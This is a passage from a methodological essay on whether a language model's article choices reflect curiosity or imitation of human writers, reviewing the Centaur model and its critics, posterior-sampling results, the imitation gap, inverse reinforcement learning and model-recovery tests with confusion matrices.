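For each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64%), Llama without the extra training 0.58 (56%), and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

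They also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. In a familiar game with magic carpets in place of spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and the specialised model 0.61. The training data had games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with three. In a three-machine game, Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the specialised model 0.98. The specialised model's parameters came from a two-machine game, which partly explains its poor result. On logic problems, a type of task that the researchers had deliberately excluded from training, Centaur scored 1.65, an improvement on Llama's 1.92.

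The *horizon task* is the most relevant test for the question of curiosity. A player sees four results from two slot machines and then has either one free choice or six. People try the less-known machine more often when they have six choices, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the task by feeding its own choices back to it. It earned about as much as people and showed a similar level of directed exploration. A network trained only to predict human choices can therefore reproduce a pattern that researchers normally read as information-seeking.

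*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result from the same task. It measured how often Centaur chose the better machine at each turn. Having more choices left did not affect Centaur as it affects people, and Centaur did not improve comparably over the turns. In a second game, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through, and some runs of Centaur never switched. Llama without the extra training switched more convincingly, although it had predicted the choices less accurately. In that game, the models were compared with a simple learning model, not with people. Still, accurate forecasts of the next choice do not guarantee realistic behaviour, and even a model that merely repeats its last choice can forecast well. Centaur also matched people's choice of goals poorly in the potion game.

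### The dispute over what Centaur's accuracy means

Some critics suspect that Centaur mostly extrapolates from earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that it beat specialised models on some tasks even without the task description, and did worse than those models on others when it had no choice history. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. Whether they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J, Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models on all four. It still beat them on two when given only the sequence of choices. But it did best with the original text, so it was also using information other than the choices.

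Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments with eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When what people saw and the feedback they got were also replaced with vague phrases like "some points", the models did worse than guessing, and they did even worse with the choice history alone. A model that only lacked information could fall back on guessing, so the strange wording probably also misled these models. The figures may therefore overstate how much the models rely on content, but they make it unlikely that choice history accounts for most of their accuracy.

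A deeper objection would stand even if all of Centaur's predictions were right. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind must propose mechanisms and rule out some behaviour. They point out that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as easily as any other. If Centaur failed, nobody would know whether to blame the data, the training method or one of its 70 billion parameters. Only about 100 million of those parameters were new and trained on the choices, but that is still ten times the number of choices.

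Other critics reach similar conclusions. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), Centaur's task in every experiment is to finish a story about a participant. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, say that simple manipulations and absurd instructions produce wildly implausible behaviour. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues described the spaceship game to other language models without training them on it. These models fit human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, which suggests that quite different systems can match the same data. Opinion outside this debate is also divided. Russ Poldrack of Stanford told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model to do all these types of tasks just like a human subject, while Olivia Guest of Radboud University called prediction "a red herring".

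These objections weaken Centaur much less as a rival than as a theory. The purpose of an imitation predictor is to forecast what people would do, and Orr and colleagues themselves recommend developing Centaur for prediction. The lack of a mechanism does limit what we can conclude from a result. If a Centaur-like network forecasts the subject model's choices better than a curiosity model does, the subject model may still be seeking information, because the network learned from people who were.

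A network like this can also help researchers find where a theory is incomplete. Binz and colleagues looked for choices between two products that Centaur predicted well and a simple psychological rule did not. The rule did not account for people sometimes choosing the product with fewer good ratings if a more reliable expert had recommended it. After they adjusted the rule, its misfit (AIC) fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. Researchers could improve a curiosity model in the same way.

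The network need not be large. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On eighteen new experiments, size mattered much more, and only three of the fourteen beat the best base model, which had no such training. Binz and colleagues, however, found that Centaur improved on its own base model in new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Choosing articles freely is very different from most of these experiments, so a researcher should test both kinds of predictor on human reading choices before deciding which is the stronger rival.

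### How a strong rival can become an unfair one

Training the predictor on the subject model's own choices is the easiest mistake to recognise. Such a predictor would learn to give B a probability of 80% whether the cause was imitation, curiosity or anything else. In the extreme case, the researcher could use the subject model's own probabilities as the predictor. No other model can predict the choices better on average, so these probabilities are useful as an upper limit, but they don't show why the subject model makes those choices.

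A milder form of this problem can enter through the prompt. A base model or Centaur forecasts each choice with the subject model's earlier choices in its prompt. After B, B, A, B, it may predict B simply because the subject model has mostly chosen B, so the forecast is partly based on the subject model's own behavior. Scoring the first choice of each session separately helps, because the prompt contains no earlier choices at that point.

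Using a base model from the subject model's own family creates a different problem. If the subject model learned a search procedure from human text, its base version may already have that procedure and the same gaps in knowledge. The "imitation" predictor would then include the procedure in dispute, so a tie or a loss for the curiosity model would be hard to interpret, though a win would be strong evidence for curiosity.

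The example of the recent local election can help show whether gaps in a base model's training data distort its predictions of what people read. If the model predicts that residents will open the article on the result far more often than they do, it may be treating the result as unknown to them because it is missing from the training data. A base model from another family might make the same error if its training also ended before the election, so a model trained on later data would be a better choice. Comparing the curiosity model with a transition table would also be useful, because the table cannot make this error.

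Another problem with recent base models is that they partly imitate chatbots instead of people, because their training data includes the large amount of chatbot-written text added to the web since late 2022. A base model trained on earlier text has seen less chatbot writing, but it knows less about recent subjects. It may also predict people less well, since Binz and colleagues found that newer base models predict human responses better. Neither choice is clearly right, and using one of each would show whether the difference matters.

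The wording of the prompt matters because it determines which human the base model imitates. The model would predict different next articles after a bored commuter's diary than after the notes of a researcher starting a new project. Suppose it gives B a 35% chance for the commuter and 85% for the researcher. Weighting the two prompts equally gives a forecast of 60%. If the subject model then opens B twice, reweighting the prompts by how well they predicted those choices favors the researcher and raises the forecast to 78%. An imitation predictor can therefore adapt to a reader without any term for learning.

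But if someone tries fifty descriptions and keeps the one that best fits the subject model, they have fitted the predictor to the subject model. More detail doesn't necessarily help either. Binz and colleagues put facts such as a participant's age, nationality and education before the transcript, and their models' predictions of that person's responses hardly changed, with effects from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Descriptions can still change how a model answers on average, which is enough to bias the comparison.

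### A checklist for a fair rival

- Use human data only. This applies to the training data, to any later tuning and to the choice of prompt. The researcher should settle all of these on recorded human choices before looking at the subject model's.
- Match the context. Both statistical models should have the same menu, descriptions and history, and the human data should come from people in an equivalent situation. Orr and colleagues complain that nobody gave Centaur's text versions of the experiments to people, who had often seen pictures or worked under time pressure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, came closer by giving language models the same slot-machine games as two earlier groups of participants, with equivalent information throughout.
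- Match the number of free parameters, counting those fitted to the subject model's choices. A curiosity model might use the score βGᵢ + ρRᵢ + κFᵢ, where G is information gain, R marks the kind of article opened last and F marks the first option on the menu. The matching imitation predictor uses β ln hᵢ + ρRᵢ + κFᵢ, where h is the predicted human probability. Each has three parameters, however many went into computing h. At β = 1 and without the habits, the predictor reproduces the human probabilities. At β = 2 it turns a human preference of 80% into 94%, which allows for a subject model that follows the majority more consistently than people do. If the researcher tries five versions of G, the rival should get five versions of h.
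- State whose behaviour the predictor represents. Psych-101 leans heavily towards participants from Western, educated and rich countries, and neither Reddit users nor Wikipedia readers stand for people in general. A curiosity model that beats a predictor built from Wikipedia clicks has beaten imitation of Wikipedia readers, and the subject model could still be imitating the scientists whose papers it also read.

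## Why the two models can predict the same choices

Even a fair imitation predictor can predict choices as well as a curiosity model, because to predict text with many authors well, a model has to infer what kind of author it is reading. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. After five statements, the network's internal state revealed the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for the first group's articles, the network wrote like that group 89% of the time.

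### When no data can separate the models

A perfect imitator of a mixed crowd chooses by a weighted average. Let πₖ(a | x) be the probability that a writer of kind k chooses option a after history x. The imitator's probability of choosing a is then

P(a | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) πₖ(a | x),

where the weight wₖ(x) is the probability that a writer of kind k produced the history. This weight is proportional to how common kind k is, multiplied by the probability that such a writer would have made each of the choices so far.

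Now suppose that all the writers choose by the softmax rule, with information gain as the score. If they share the same β and the same beliefs, and the subject model has those beliefs too, then every πₖ is the same function. The weights add up to 1, so the average is

P(a | x) = exp(βG(a, x)) / Σ_b exp(βG(b, x)),

where G is the subject model's own information gain. This is exactly the curiosity model. The two models are therefore not identifiable here, however many choices a researcher collects. It would also be a mistake to ask which model is true, since a subject model that copies these writers perfectly does choose by how much it can learn.

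The equality fails when the writers differ in β. Suppose half of them have a β of 1 and half a β of 5. When one article offers 0.5 bits more information than the other, the imitator opens it 77% of the time, as a single curious chooser with a β of about 2.4 would. When the difference is 2 bits, the imitator opens the more informative article 94% of the time, which corresponds to a β of only 1.4, so no single β fits both cases.

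The imitator's weights also shift with its own choices, as they did between the commuter's diary and the researcher's notes. If it opens the more informative article five times in a row when the difference is 0.5 bits, its chance of doing so again rises from 77% to 89%, while a single curious chooser's chance would stay at 77%.

### Why near-overlap takes 3,000 choices

Suppose B offers 1 bit more information than A, and the subject model follows a curiosity model with a β of 1. The imitation predictor's forecasts happen to match a β of 0.9. The curiosity model gives B a probability of 0.731 and the predictor gives it 0.711. The true model's average log-likelihood advantage per choice is the KL divergence, the same measure that Murdock and colleagues applied to Darwin's reading:

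0.731 ln(0.731/0.711) + 0.269 ln(0.269/0.289) ≈ 0.001 nats.

A researcher needs about 3,000 choices to reach an expected log-likelihood ratio of 3 nats, which makes the true model's likelihood about 20 times the rival's. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

With 3,000 choices, the wrong model would still come out ahead in roughly one record in nine, because the log-likelihood ratio varies between records with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Reducing that to one in a hundred would take about 11,000 choices. The number of choices needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the forecasts. If the predictor matched a β of 0.5, which gives B a probability of 0.622, about 114 choices would be enough for an expected log-likelihood ratio of 3.

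These numbers apply only if the researcher fixes both forecasts in advance. In a fair comparison, the researcher would fit a separate sensitivity for the imitation predictor, which here would multiply its log-odds by 1/0.9. The two models would then agree on every pair of articles, whatever the difference in information gain. Collecting more choices would only give a more precise estimate of the multiplier, so the task matters more than the sample size.

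### Agents that learned to experiment by copying

The derivation assumes that an imitator can learn a rule for seeking information. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by training a neural network only to predict an expert program's actions. In each episode, hidden cause-and-effect relationships linked five variables. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed what changed, then used its findings to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The network took no actions of its own until the test.

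Variable D never influenced variable E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but in the test episodes the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent experimented, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its actions matched the optimal strategy more closely than shortcuts such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far.

A second experiment required the agent to choose what to test. Each episode now had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The expert tested only those five. Lampinen and colleagues kept some sets of variables out of the training data, then counted how often the agent tested each relevant variable exactly once and left the others alone. The agent quickly learned to do this on sets it had never seen.

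Sensible experiments in an unfamiliar situation are therefore not evidence against imitation. But the cue made the task much easier than free exploration, because the agent could succeed by testing whatever was marked, without estimating which experiment would teach it the most. It also had effectively unlimited training data, all of it expert demonstrations.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, an older language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of a game in which the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture determines the reward. The answer in the examples was always one of two of these properties, and the answer in the test was the third. The model solved the test reliably only if the examples included explanations and written-out reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues point out that ordinary training text is full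 of such material, for instance in scientific articles and accounts of fixing software. So a language model can learn from the stated reasons for an experiment as well as from the experiment itself.

### Exploration that nobody demonstrated

Imitation can also produce exploration when none of the demonstrators explored. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a network on games with five slot machines, whose payoffs were noisy and differed on average. The researchers knew the best machine in each game and trained the network to predict it from a record of earlier plays, most of them chosen at random. The network then played new games, starting with no record of plays and drawing each action from its predicted probabilities. Over 500 plays, it did as well as two standard algorithms designed to explore.

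The network explores because its predictions express uncertainty. Before the first play, each machine is equally likely to be the best, so the network tries them all. As results come in, the probabilities concentrate on one machine and the exploration fades. Choosing each option with the probability that it is the best is called *posterior sampling*. Lee and colleagues proved that a network trained this way does exactly that. Their proof mainly assumes that the network fits the training data perfectly and that the plays in the records depend only on earlier results, not on hidden knowledge of the best machine.

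The weighted average above describes the same process. Suppose there are five experts, each of whom always plays one machine, and each expert's weight is the probability that the expert is right. A player who picks an expert at random by these weights on each turn will explore, even though none of the experts does.

Posterior sampling still differs from choosing by information gain. Suppose a sixth machine never paid anything but displayed the number of the best machine. Posterior sampling would never play it, because that machine can't be the best. Its information gain is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible in this game, so a curiosity model would favour it. A language model that explores uncertain options and then settles on one was therefore not necessarily trying to learn.

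Later theory also covers other rules. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) treats the method of Lee and colleagues as one case of learning from an expert algorithm. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) describes a general result in which the network converges to an algorithm as the data grow, if that algorithm generates both the histories and the actions in the training data. When the algorithm is a curiosity rule, this convergence gives the exact overlap derived above.

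Trained networks do not quite reach this ideal. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, checked two properties that any posterior sampler must have. First, the next choice should depend only on each machine's number of plays and total payoff, so sorting the record by payoff should not change the choice. Second, if the network generates further plays and payoffs itself, its choice probabilities should stay the same on average, because results it made up give it no new information about the machines.

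Lee and colleagues' network and two variants failed the first check in every setting. Only the variants could generate payoffs, and they failed the second check in all but two settings. A version designed to ignore the order of plays still failed when the researchers replaced the payoffs with others with nearly the same total. Yet one variant earned almost as much as a true posterior sampler in one type of game, so we can't tell what procedure a network uses from how well it explores.

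The checks on the first property averaged over 5,000 games and could detect very small deviations. They show that the networks deviate systematically, but not that the deviations are large. Chen and colleagues use a definition of posterior sampling that also covers an average over imitated policies, so exact overlap is probably best treated as a limiting case.

How a model turns predictions into choices matters too. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) considers a choice between a machine that always pays zero and a noisy one whose average payoff is known to be negative. Suppose a program draws one possible payoff for the noisy machine and plays that machine whenever the draw is positive. If the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, the program will choose wrongly 16% of the time, however long it plays. A single draw doesn't distinguish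 random variation in payoffs from uncertainty about the average, so the program keeps playing the noisy machine even though it has nothing more to learn about that machine's average payoff.

### When the writer knew something the model does not

Copying goes wrong when the demonstrator's choices depended on information the copier lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one box holds a prize and another a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and that it held the prize, but not what the expert had been told.

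A model trained on these records opens each box half the time, which is reasonable. But in the records a prize follows every choice, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, and the model treats its own random choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this "self-delusion".

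With a third option, the chooser can look under both lids before opening a box. The expert doesn't need to look and never does, so a perfect imitator never looks either. Looking under the lids or opening either box reveals where the prize is, so all three options have an information gain of 1 bit, and a curiosity model would look a third of the time. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses the term "imitation gap" for this kind of failure, in which the demonstrators could see more than the imitator and so never demonstrated the exploration it needs.

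Ortega and colleagues also examined a game with repeated choices. An expert plays the best of five slot machines 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know which machine is best tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If the imitator counts its own choice as though the expert had made it, the probability that machine 3 is best is 33%, and the chance of playing it again is 27%. If it counts only the result, those figures are 8% and 14%.

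This effect accumulates over twenty rounds. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each kind of imitator. Two of the three that counted their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine, while all three that counted only results ended up mostly on the best one. In a study of reading choices, the first kind would seem to have a habit of repeating its choices. The repetition term that belongs in both statistical models would then absorb some of this behavior, and the researcher might not notice that imitation caused it.

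Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if someone who knew the answer had written the name. Similarly, a subject model that opened an obscure article by chance might then choose like a specialist who had a reason to open it.

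Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations reveal most of what the expert knew. The effect also did not prevent success in the other two studies, because the expert of Lampinen and colleagues began each episode without knowing the causal links and so had to demonstrate how to find them, while Lee and colleagues assumed that the recorded plays contained no hidden knowledge. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) adds that an imitator can eventually come close to the expert's performance if it practises, the expert shows what it would have done in the imitator's place, and the hidden information becomes clear over time. Ordinary training on text prediction does not include this kind of practice.

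### Conditions for overlap

The two models make the same predictions when three conditions hold:

- The writers and the subject model have the same relevant knowledge, so they would learn the same amount from each option.
- The writers are of one kind, with the same rule and the same sensitivity to information.
- The context is familiar enough for the imitator to have learned what writers do in it.

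A language model rarely meets the first condition exactly. It was trained on more text than any one writer has read, but it has no access to what the writer could see in the room, remember from the day before, or learn after the model's training ended.

Douglas and colleagues use a card game to show that training on a mix of writers causes problems even when no information is hidden. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who pick at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that learned from these players, when prompted to produce a winning game, will also start with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would pick two more and win. It often starts with a heart because its first move reflects how the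 players it learned from usually continue rather than how it would continue itself.

Long investigations have the same structure. If most readers give up after one dull introductory article, an imitator may avoid that article even though the imitator would have kept reading and reached the useful ones.

In the card game, retraining the model on its own winning games raises its chance of starting with a diamond from one-third to one-half, and a second round raises it to two-thirds. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this process leads to the best strategy, and they argue that common methods of training assistants work partly this way. Training that rewards a subject model's own successes may therefore make it stop choosing like a human writer, even if it isn't curious. Even if an imitation predictor fails on an assistant's choices, we can't attribute them to curiosity unless a curiosity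 model predicts them better.

For unfamiliar contexts, the best evidence comes from Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*. They trained networks like those of Lee and colleagues, with and without an explicit curiosity term, and tested them on slot machines with increasingly noisy payoffs. The curiosity term favoured machines whose average payoff a second network predicted badly. As the noise increased, losses grew more slowly for the version with the term, especially when expert choices had dominated the training records, but most of this advantage disappeared at the highest noise levels. A network with a curiosity term and one without can thus behave alike in familiar games and differ in new ones.

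### An older version of the problem

Researchers have faced a similar difficulty for decades in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they try to infer the rewards an agent is pursuing from its choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case, in which every action earns the same reward and all behaviour is therefore optimal.

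Replacing strictly optimal choice with the softmax rule does not solve this. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that when an agent cares about future rewards as well as immediate ones, many rewards remain possible even if the observer knows every choice probability exactly. Suppose an agent moves among ten web pages with three links each, and the observer must infer thirty rewards, one for each link. The probabilities on each page add up to 1, so the observer has only twenty independent numbers. Ten quantities remain undetermined, and they correspond to the value of being on each page. A reader who opens an index, for example, may want the index itself or the pages it leads to.

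Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two settings of how much it values the future, can determine its rewards up to a constant. Comparing curiosity with imitation also requires varied tasks, but the comparison is more ambiguous because the imitation predictor doesn't assume that the subject model has a goal.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the ambiguity is harmless when every candidate reward leads to the same outcome in the intended use. A developer who only wants to predict the next article chosen from a familiar menu can use either model. The choice between them matters for predicting what the subject model will do when the menu or the subject model's knowledge changes.

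### Does learned information-seeking count as curiosity?

Even perfect data would leave a disagreement about the word. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language model agents explore "stochastically" and that researchers should not call this curiosity. They would reserve the term for systems that meet four commitments, which they draw from earlier work on curiosity in reinforcement learning:

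1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. These predictions improve during the task because of what the system observes.
3. The system chooses actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. The improvement lasts beyond the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once.

A fifth commitment, that the system chooses its own questions, applies only in open-ended settings. None of the commitments concerns where the ability came from, so a search procedure that a model learned by copying people could qualify as curiosity. The dispute is about what present systems do.

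The main objection is that language models already learn in context. Some researchers describe this as an implicit form of Bayesian inference, which means updating beliefs by the rules of probability. On that view, a model that reads the results of its own experiments is learning from its environment in the relevant sense.

Amayuelas and colleagues largely grant this for the first two commitments and deny it for the other two. In their view, better predictions do not by themselves direct the agent's actions, which follow the task's rewards, retrieved examples and whatever else is in the context. The improvement is also lost when the observations drop out of the context. They add that changing the prompt or how the model samples its output cannot fix either problem.

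The denial of the third commitment is an empirical claim, and it seems too strong for language models in general. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, the right conclusion is that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which is weaker than saying it is absent. If a curiosity model forecast a subject model's choices better than a fair imitation predictor did, that would be evidence that the third commitment holds.

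A fixed network can also support such choices if the system around it is built to make them, as in Elmoznino and colleagues' experiments. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that work as a step towards the third commitment, but one limited to settings where actions do not change the environment.

Under the proposed test for the third commitment, the agent should prefer the most informative action when several are about equally useful for the task. If the two models' predictions overlap exactly, a perfect imitator of curious writers would pass this behavioural part of the test. The preference must also disappear when researchers remove the internal signal behind it, so they need access to the model's internals.

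The fourth commitment is more debatable. A person who could no longer form lasting memories would fail it, however eagerly they explored a room. But a software system can meet it easily, because saved notes count if they improve later predictions and choices. Amayuelas and colleagues say that WorldLLM, a system by Levy and colleagues that records hypotheses in plain language, meets all four commitments without any change to a model's weights. The same language model could then count as curious or not depending on whether its developer gave it a way to save notes. This standard is sensible for designing research agents, which need to build on earlier findings, but less useful for explaining why a model opened article B within a single session.

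Andreas suggests that a language model trained on many authors has no single set of beliefs or goals, but can act like one author when the context calls for it. Any curiosity in its choices might then belong to the writer it is simulating. For example, a model simulating a curious novice should open an introduction to a subject it can already explain well.

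## Testing the comparison on simulated choices first

Curiosity and imitation can predict more similar choices on one task than on another, and a researcher can measure this overlap before collecting any real choices. In *model recovery*, the researcher simulates choices from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to those choices, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated them. The researcher can identify every mistake because the source of the simulated choices is known, unlike the source of real ones.

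In a version of the running example small enough to work out by hand, one model gives article B a probability of 0.8 at every turn, another gives it 0.6, and each record has 20 turns. The first model has the higher likelihood when the record contains B at least 15 times, and otherwise the second does. The comparison therefore correctly identifies 80% of the first model's records and 87% of the second's. With 100 turns, both figures rise above 98%.

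The example is too easy because it leaves out the fitted sensitivities. If they were included, the two models would tie on every record of a single pair of articles, so the simulated test has to include the fitting.

### The procedure

1. Fix the task as planned for the real experiment, including the menus, the turns per session and the number of sessions.
2. Take one candidate, which may be a curiosity model or an imitation predictor, and draw a value for each of its free parameters.
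3. Simulate a full record of choices with those values.
4. Fit every candidate to the record, using the same software and scoring as for the real data, and note which one wins.
5. Repeat this many times for every candidate and tabulate the results.

In the resulting table, called the *confusion matrix*, each row is a source and each column is a winner. Perfect recovery puts 100% in every diagonal cell. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends printing the matrix in the main text of any paper whose conclusion depends on comparing models. It picks winners with a formula that penalises extra parameters. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* (Poschl, 2026) combines recovery tests with cross-validation, which scores each model on data left out of the fitting.

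Choosing which parameter values to simulate takes the most judgement, because two models can behave differently at some values and alike at others. For example, two models that both rank B above A are almost indistinguishable when the sensitivity is near 0 or very high. Wilson and Collins advise drawing values from the range found in fits to real data. If there are no real data yet, they suggest using published values, or a very wide range for a new model. After collecting the real choices, the researcher should check that the fitted values fall inside the simulated range, and rerun the simulations if they don't.

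The number of simulated records limits the precision of the table. If 40 of 100 records are attributed to the wrong model, the standard error of that rate is about 5 percentage points, and 1,000 records reduce it to about 1.5. With 100 records of 100 choices each, five curiosity models and five imitation predictors already require 100,000 simulated choices, and all ten candidates must assign a probability to each one. The slowest quantities to compute, such as information gain and the predicted human probabilities, don't depend on the fitted weights, so the program can compute them once per record and reuse them throughout the fit.

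The same records can also be used to test *parameter recovery*, by comparing the fitted values with the ones that generated the data. Aberg, Antle and Paz (2025), in *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, ran both tests on 200 virtual participants, using models of human learning with and without a term for uncertainty. The true and fitted weights correlated at 0.96 for expected payoff and 0.97 for uncertainty, and neither weight distorted the estimate of the other.

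### Simulating from a language model

Simulating choices from a transition table is easy because the program only looks up the last page and draws the next one. Simulating them from a base model or a network like Centaur takes more care. Namazova and colleagues started Centaur's prompt with the task instructions and the first options. On each turn, their program drew a choice from the model's probabilities and added that choice and its result to the prompt. Each simulated participant began with a fresh prompt and a new random seed.

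The simulated choices were drawn at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature, the records would come from a different model than the one the researcher means to test. If the imitation predictor also has a fitted sensitivity and bonuses for position and repetition, the program must apply these before drawing. In a reading task, the "result" is the text of the chosen article, as the subject model would see it.

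Each choice the predictor makes needs to be added to its prompt before it makes the next one. If it instead draws one choice at each turn of a real record, every draw follows a history that someone else produced. For example, if the subject model opened B on nine of its first ten turns, those nine choices are in the predictor's prompt at turn eleven, whatever it would have chosen itself. The simulated "imitation" choices then reflect the subject model's preference. Drawing from a real record also misses effects that appear only when an imitator reacts to its own behaviour. Ortega and colleagues observed one such effect, in which an imitator treats its own accidental choice as an expert's.

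The program also has to recompute a curiosity model's scores after every choice, because a simulated reader that has opened article B usually has less to learn from the next article on the same subject. If the score is based on the subject model's own uncertainty, the program has to put the simulated history into a copy of the subject model and measure its uncertainty again. Starting every choice in a fresh session avoids this extra computation, but it also removes any evidence that depends on history.

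Namazova and colleagues found that some runs of Centaur never adapted when the better option became the worse one, while others hovered between 40% and 60%, as if guessing. They also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which players must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to outdated rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

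Centaur did better in the spaceship game. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, its simulated players formed the same two clusters as people, one that planned ahead and one that mostly repeated choices that had been rewarded. A similar share of players fell in between.

In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), an automated system revised psychological theories using choices simulated by Centaur. The revised theories predicted new human data better than the established theories it started from. According to the paper, this worked because a simulator needs to be accurate only in the respects that the comparisons use. Errors should matter more when the theories make similar predictions, or when the task is unlike the simulator's training data. Both are probably true when comparing curiosity with imitation in free reading. Before relying on simulated readers, a researcher should therefore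 compare them with real ones, for instance on how often they change subject.

### Reading the table in both directions

In Wilson and Collins's worked example, a player chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one of which pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. Five models describe how the player might choose:

- guessing, with a fixed bias towards one machine (one parameter);
- repeating a choice that paid and switching after one that didn't, with some random choices mixed in (one parameter);
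- learning the value of each machine from its payoffs (two parameters);
- repeating recent choices out of habit, whatever they paid (two parameters);
- learning and habit combined (four parameters).

Wilson and Collins simulated 100 records from each model and chose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, BIC = −2 ln L + k ln T, where L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of choices. With 1,000 choices, each parameter adds 6.9 to the BIC, so the combined model beats biased guessing only if its log-likelihood is at least 10.4 nats higher.

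The comparison selected biased guessing for all the records that model had generated, but selected the combined model for only 30% of the records generated by the combined model. Noise in the choices explains much of this. Wilson and Collins drew the sensitivities from a distribution in which about two-fifths of the values are below 0.5. At 0.5, a player who chose by value alone and knew both payoff rates exactly would pick the better machine only 57% of the time. Someone guessing with a fixed bias of 57% would produce much the same record, and the biased-guessing model has fewer parameters.

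With real data, the researcher knows the winner and wants to know the source. The *inversion matrix* gives the probability of each source for each possible winner. If all the models are equally probable beforehand, dividing each cell of the confusion matrix by its column total gives the inversion matrix.

This reverses the ranking of the two models. When the combined model won, it had generated the data 97% of the time, because the percentages imply that it won on only about one of the 400 records from other models. Biased guessing had generated the data in only 54% of its wins, since it also won on about 85 records from other models. When Wilson and Collins reduced the noise by adding 1 to every sensitivity, the models became much easier to tell apart, and the values in both matrices became more concentrated on the diagonal.

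Like the combined model, a curiosity model with several terms might often lose the comparison when it is true, but a win could still be good evidence for it. A simple imitation predictor could win many comparisons just because the subject model's choices are noisy.

Here is an invented example for curiosity and imitation:

| Source of the simulated choices | Curiosity model wins | Imitation predictor wins |
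|---|---|---|
| Curiosity model | 70% | 30% |
| Imitation predictor | 40% | 60% |

If curiosity and imitation are equally probable beforehand, the probability that a curiosity win is correct is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.40), or 64%. For an imitation win, it is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 67%. A sceptic who gave curiosity a prior probability of 20% would raise it only to 30% after a curiosity win.

Reducing false alarms helps most to make a curiosity win more convincing. Identifying all of the curiosity records, instead of 70%, would raise the chance that a curiosity win is correct to 71%. Cutting the share of imitation records mistaken for curiosity from 40% to 20% would raise it to 78%.

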